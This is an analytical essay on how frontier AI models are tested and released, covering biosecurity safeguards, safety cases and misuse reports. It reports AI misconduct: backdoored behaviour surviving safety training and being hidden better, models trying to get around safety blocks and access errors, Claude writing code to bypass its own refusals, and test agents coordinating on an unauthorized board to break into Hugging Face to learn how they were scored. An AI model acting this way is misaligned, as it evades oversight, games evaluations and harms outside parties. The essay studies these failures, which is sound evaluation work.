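Further training can reveal an ability that a model isn't showing, as it did when OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing biology questions. A large improvement after training on a few examples suggests that the model already had the ability, since it can't learn much virology from a handful of questions. After extensive training, it is harder to tell whether the training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one.

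Training away bad behavior and then testing again is much less reliable. In the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behavior. Barez and colleagues suggest this is likely because the model already behaved safely without the trigger, so the training had almost nothing to correct. Training against examples of the bad behavior often taught the model to conceal it better. A model that passes the tests after safety training may therefore still have the hidden behavior.

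Evaluators with access to the training data can check whether a model has seen a test before. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that knowledge about evaluations, acquired in training, may make a model behave more safely even when it never mentions a test. An evaluator who could search the training data for descriptions of tests would know when to treat a model's safety scores with more caution.

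Training data can't show what a model learned from it. Barez and colleagues point out that methods that trace a behavior to particular training examples ignore the computation inside the model. These methods can therefore suggest where a behavior came from, but they don't identify the mechanism that produces it. A model may also learn to recognize tests in general from many examples, none of which would look suspicious in a search of the data.

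Developers can keep tests from leaking directly into training data by writing them after training ends, as OpenAI did for two of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions. In one, a second model blocked an action as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5 percent of runs, and Astra never did. In the other, the model met an obstacle such as an access error. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64 percent of runs, compared with 19 percent for Astra. Astra can't have memorized these tests, but it could still have recognized that it was being tested.

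## Release decisions and the record of deployed use

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even when tests haven't settled how dangerous it is. They usually defend a release by arguing that the model can't give dangerous help, that it might be able to and so has safeguards as a precaution, or that it can but the safeguards will stop it.

### Three arguments for release

If a model lacks a dangerous ability, it is safe in that respect even after someone removes its safeguards. OpenAI needed this kind of argument for gpt-oss because anyone could train away the model's refusals. The evidence for the argument is low scores on tests that drew out the model's full ability.

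When tests are inconclusive, a developer can treat a dangerous capability as present. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The tests in its *System card* (2025) included virology tasks, expert red-teaming and trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model gave enough help to require ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter level of protection, so it released the model with them.

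OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI treated the system as having "High" biological capability, but acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both developers acted on the possibility that their models were dangerous, although neither card proves that they were. The safeguards might hinder scientists by blocking legitimate requests.

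Once a developer accepts that a model has a dangerous ability, the decision to release it depends on how well the safeguards work. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that Anthropic's own tests found Claude Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a biological weapon "significant uplift". Anthropic released the model with classifiers that block dangerous biology requests, then later rewrote them to block about 85 percent fewer requests. Many of the requests it stopped blocking were probably harmless, but red-team results for the old classifiers don't automatically apply to the new ones.

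Anthropic released its next model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra protections in biology and cybersecurity. A refusal rate therefore applies only to the form tested, unlike a capability score, which applies to both.

Safeguards also protect only the traffic that passes through them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a large volume of use without such filters. Tests of the filtered public version can't show how safe those chats were.

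Developers can also restrict who may use a model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model that the company offered in June 2026 to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners. The model's safety depends partly on how well OpenAI checks those users, which testers can't measure by prompting the model.

### The case of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern new ones. Anthropic therefore relies on safeguards for known weapons, but for new ones it argues that the model isn't capable enough.

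Anthropic based the second conclusion on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests and didn't improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic had used the same approach for Claude Opus 5, which it judged to pose no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5.

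Comparing two models on the same tests is easier than measuring how dangerous either one is, because many errors in the tests affect both. But if the verdict on Mythos 5.1 was wrong, the verdict on Opus 5.5 is probably wrong too. Anthropic was somewhat uncertain about the earlier verdict, which relied mostly on a small number of experts who judged the model's strategic thinking, ideas and technical advice.

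Three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. Even if a third of all comparable experts would have found the model good enough to replace a specialist, there would be about a 30 percent chance, (2/3)³, that none of these three did. Their detailed criticisms may be more informative than a yes or no, but three people can't represent every kind of expert who might misuse the model.

An automated test in which the model designed RNA sequences may also have underestimated what the model can do. Anthropic allowed two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's prices. A well-funded group could spend far more. Anthropic could address this by showing whether the score rises with a larger budget.

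Anthropic also had to judge which weaknesses were serious enough to show that a model wasn't dangerous. It said Opus 5.5 didn't improve on several of them, but not whether it improved on the others. A series of modest improvements could eventually produce a dangerous model, as with the successive releases of open-weight models. Checking particular weaknesses gives some protection, because a model that overcame them would no longer pass on the basis of a similar overall score.

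The CB-2 threshold had also changed. The Next Web reports that it used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might provide significant uplift but judged that they didn't meet the new threshold. A model can therefore fall below CB-2 and still significantly help a capable group. The new wording may better separate ordinary research assistance from the ability to replace a specialist, but the same test results might have led to a different verdict under the old wording.

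Anthropic applied the same expanded safeguards against known biological weapons to Opus 5.5 as to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The card also reports that, when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model Anthropic evaluated. It did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons, so the weakness wasn't general. But if a model refuses less often as an agent, preventing misuse depends more on safeguards outside the model.

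In cybersecurity, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a null result that is only as strong as the search behind it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. For example, the claim that a model won't help a novice make a known biological weapon might depend on three others: classifiers block most dangerous requests, monitoring catches people who keep trying, and thieves can't steal the model's weights.

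Red-teaming can provide direct evidence for the first of these and some evidence for the second. The third requires a test of the company's computer security. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic lists its protections against known weapons as classifiers, later monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty program, threat intelligence, rapid response and weight security. Tests of the model's replies cover only some of these protections.

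Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its argument about misalignment in a similar form. One of its eight main claims is that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each reason supports a weaker conclusion, "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

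As with repeated red-team campaigns, these reasons together make a strong case only if they are independent. If Anthropic's earlier models also concealed their misalignment during tests, its experience with those models and its tests of the new ones would be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

Kaur suggests calculating the maximum strength of each piece of evidence in a safety case. If the developer's confidence exceeded what the combined evidence could support, the case would be unsound. Kaur isn't sure this would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments, and hasn't worked out how to combine the two.

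### What test reports leave out

Kaur also made a preliminary review of nine public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, ranging from the 2023 report on GPT-4 to the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4. The developers gave exact counts of both failures and trials for only one harm rate, probably the Claude 2 result of four harmful cases among 328 prompts. None of the documents gave the correlation between trials.

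The review doesn't show whether the 2026 cards are better, and Kaur leaves the full audit for a separate paper. To weigh a null result in any such document, a reader needs:

- the hazard, the threat model and the method of searching for failures
- what counted as one trial, and how many trials and failures there were
- the number of replies per prompt and the correlation between related trials
- how often the same search succeeds against a model known to have the dangerous ability, and against an acceptable model
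- how closely the prompts resemble real use
- how often the judge misses harmful replies or flags harmless ones

Kaur's proposed reporting template covers all of these except the judge's error rates. Testing against a model known to have the dangerous ability would partly reveal the judge's misses, because the search would appear to fail when the judge overlooked a dangerous output. Reporting the judge's error rates separately would show whether the testers needed better attacks or a better judge.

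Kaur also proposes that, before seeing the results, developers publish the harms they will test for, how they will choose prompts, and their criteria for release. This would make it harder to weaken the standard after a bad result. If a harm is too rare for a feasible benchmark to rule out, Kaur recommends that developers say so and name the other evidence they rely on, rather than report only that they saw no failures.

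The STREAM framework is another way to check what developers disclose about chemical and biological capability tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three of the most detailed reports available, those on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers need good reporting of these tests to judge the argument that a model lacks an ability, just as they need failure counts to judge the argument that its safeguards work.

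### Who does the testing

Developers run most of the tests behind their own release decisions. They also choose which outsiders test a model before release and how much access to give them. This access varies considerably. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, while SecureBio used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without filters or trained refusals.

Frontier Design and METR tested Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In the system card's summary, Anthropic cites outside testing for its conclusion about AI research but not for its conclusion about chemical and biological weapons. It also disclosed no outside assessment of those weapons risks for Mythos 5.1, the model used for comparison. Readers must therefore rely heavily on Anthropic's judgment for the part of the release decision where the evidence is most subjective.

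Kaur argues that better methods can't remove a developer's conflict of interest, and that independent evaluators should check whether a test's design can support the claim made from it. An outsider who only reruns the developer's prompts may confirm the score without noticing that the sample was too small. Kaur judges that METR, AISI and Anthropic's safety policy focus more on whether safe behavior carries over to new kinds of attack than on sample sizes or representative prompts.

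Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including with documented adversarial testing. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Neither law sets a minimum number of trials or a maximum harm rate.

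### Five cases of biological research

After releasing a model, developers can learn from how people use it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of research that could support biological weapons. The company found them while investigating accounts that had evaded its regional restrictions or hidden the purpose of their work.

| Research | Claude's part | What the safeguards did |
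|---|---|---|
| Changing chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade immunity | Editing research documents and writing code for a platform that served the researchers | Blocked requests for help with the grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Study planning, data analysis and editing | Confined the work to two weaker models |
| Immune-evasion genes in orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Drafting a complete grant application in about an hour | Allowed the work |
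| Designing molecules based on venom toxins | Building a catalog of toxins and a system for designing new ones | Largely allowed the work |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research program | Computational research and progress reports | Largely allowed the work |

In the chikungunya case, the blocked request came through a platform for researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform's developers added a feature that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the later code for this feature, which the developers had presented as a way to reduce needless refusals. In a red-team test, the original block would count as a success, but the test wouldn't show whether the researchers got their answer elsewhere. Testers would also need to check harmless-looking programming tasks to find the help Claude gave the platform.

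In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5. Anthropic believes its stronger safeguards kept the researcher away from more capable models. It describes the help as mostly clerical and thinks the uplift was limited. That is plausible for these models, but Anthropic had to judge it from the conversations and the models' capabilities, because nobody could observe how the same researcher would have worked without them. The case also shows that a developer has to keep testing older models after releasing a better protected one.

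The other three cases show how hard it is to judge dual-use research from its outputs. The poxvirus application concerned deleting a gene to weaken the virus, which could help in developing a vaccine. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the gene's effect. In the venom case, the stated goal was to develop medicines, but the catalog also covered molecules that cause paralysis. In the last case, the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of certain toxins vague, which is suspicious but doesn't establish that the researcher intended to build a weapon.

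Anthropic had designed its classifier mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, so the classifier intentionally allowed much of the toxin research. Even an accurate test showing that the classifier stops novices would provide little reassurance about trained scientists working on new compounds. The trials with human participants described earlier leave a similar gap, since most measured how much AI helps novices.

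Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can't give the same assurance about today's models. It now favors offering the most advanced biological capabilities only through programs for trusted users, because classifiers can't reliably detect a scientist's intent.

The five cases don't show that Claude helped anyone create a biological weapon. Anthropic doesn't assert that the scientists intended harm, and it presents the cases as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern routinely evade its controls, not that an attack is imminent. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, goes further in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, calling the cases "chilling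 examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. The published details support Anthropic's reading better than his. The word "blocked" in the headline is also misleading, because Claude gave at least some help in all five cases.

The report also includes more direct evidence of harm. In one cyberattack, criminals copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. A group in Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and then test-fired one. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to work out why. These cases show people using a model in real attacks and weapons development, but they don't show how much slower those people would have been without it.

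### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI hadn't authorized, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers.

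As with Astra's supply-chain attacks, a score for the assigned tasks would not have measured this danger. Testing a single agent might also have missed it, since the agents worked together. Because they did, the actions of the 700 participants are closer to a single failure than to 700 separate ones, so the incident gives a poor estimate of how often such attacks would occur.

The attack ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. Testing can therefore cause harm if the developer fails to contain its agents or to notice quickly when they leave the test.

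### What the record misses

Records of misuse are mostly counts of what developers detected. Anthropic, for example, analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The total number of such accounts would be 1,664 if it caught half of them, or 16,640 if it caught one in 20. A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection or both. Dividing the bans by the total number of users would give a rate of detected misuse, not actual misuse.

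Developers could estimate how much misuse they miss by having testers create accounts and imitate known misusers without warning the monitoring team. If the team found only 30 of 100 such accounts, that would be some evidence that it misses many real ones. The estimate would be too low if real misusers were better at hiding than the testers.

The same uncertainty applies when monitoring finds no misuse. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models during the period its September report covers. Stronger safeguards may have prevented such activity, or it may have gone undetected.

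Some activity is difficult to monitor. Users of the chikungunya researchers' platform reached Claude through a service that kept no record of their conversations. The rocket developers divided their work among many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search could not include activity that Anthropic was unable to link to those institutions.

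Developers have even less information about how people use open-weight models. One China-based group in Anthropic's report used a model on its internal network alongside Claude to build software for planning military strikes. Anthropic could see the work done with Claude, but someone who used only the private model wouldn't appear in its records. Detected misuse of commercial models could therefore fall because the people misusing them had switched to open-weight ones.

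Anthropic chose which cases to publish and states that they are notable examples rather than typical misuse. The company has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, and the report supports its case for offering advanced biology through trusted-user programs. Anthropic also discloses damaging facts, such as Claude drafting the poxvirus application and writing code to bypass its own refusals, which makes the report more credible than a list of successful blocks would be.

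Outsiders can check some cyber cases. Microsoft separately described a method of stealing data and delivering malware that also appears in Anthropic's report, and Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI had identified the attackers. The biology cases are much harder to check because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly to avoid exposing scientists who may have done nothing wrong.
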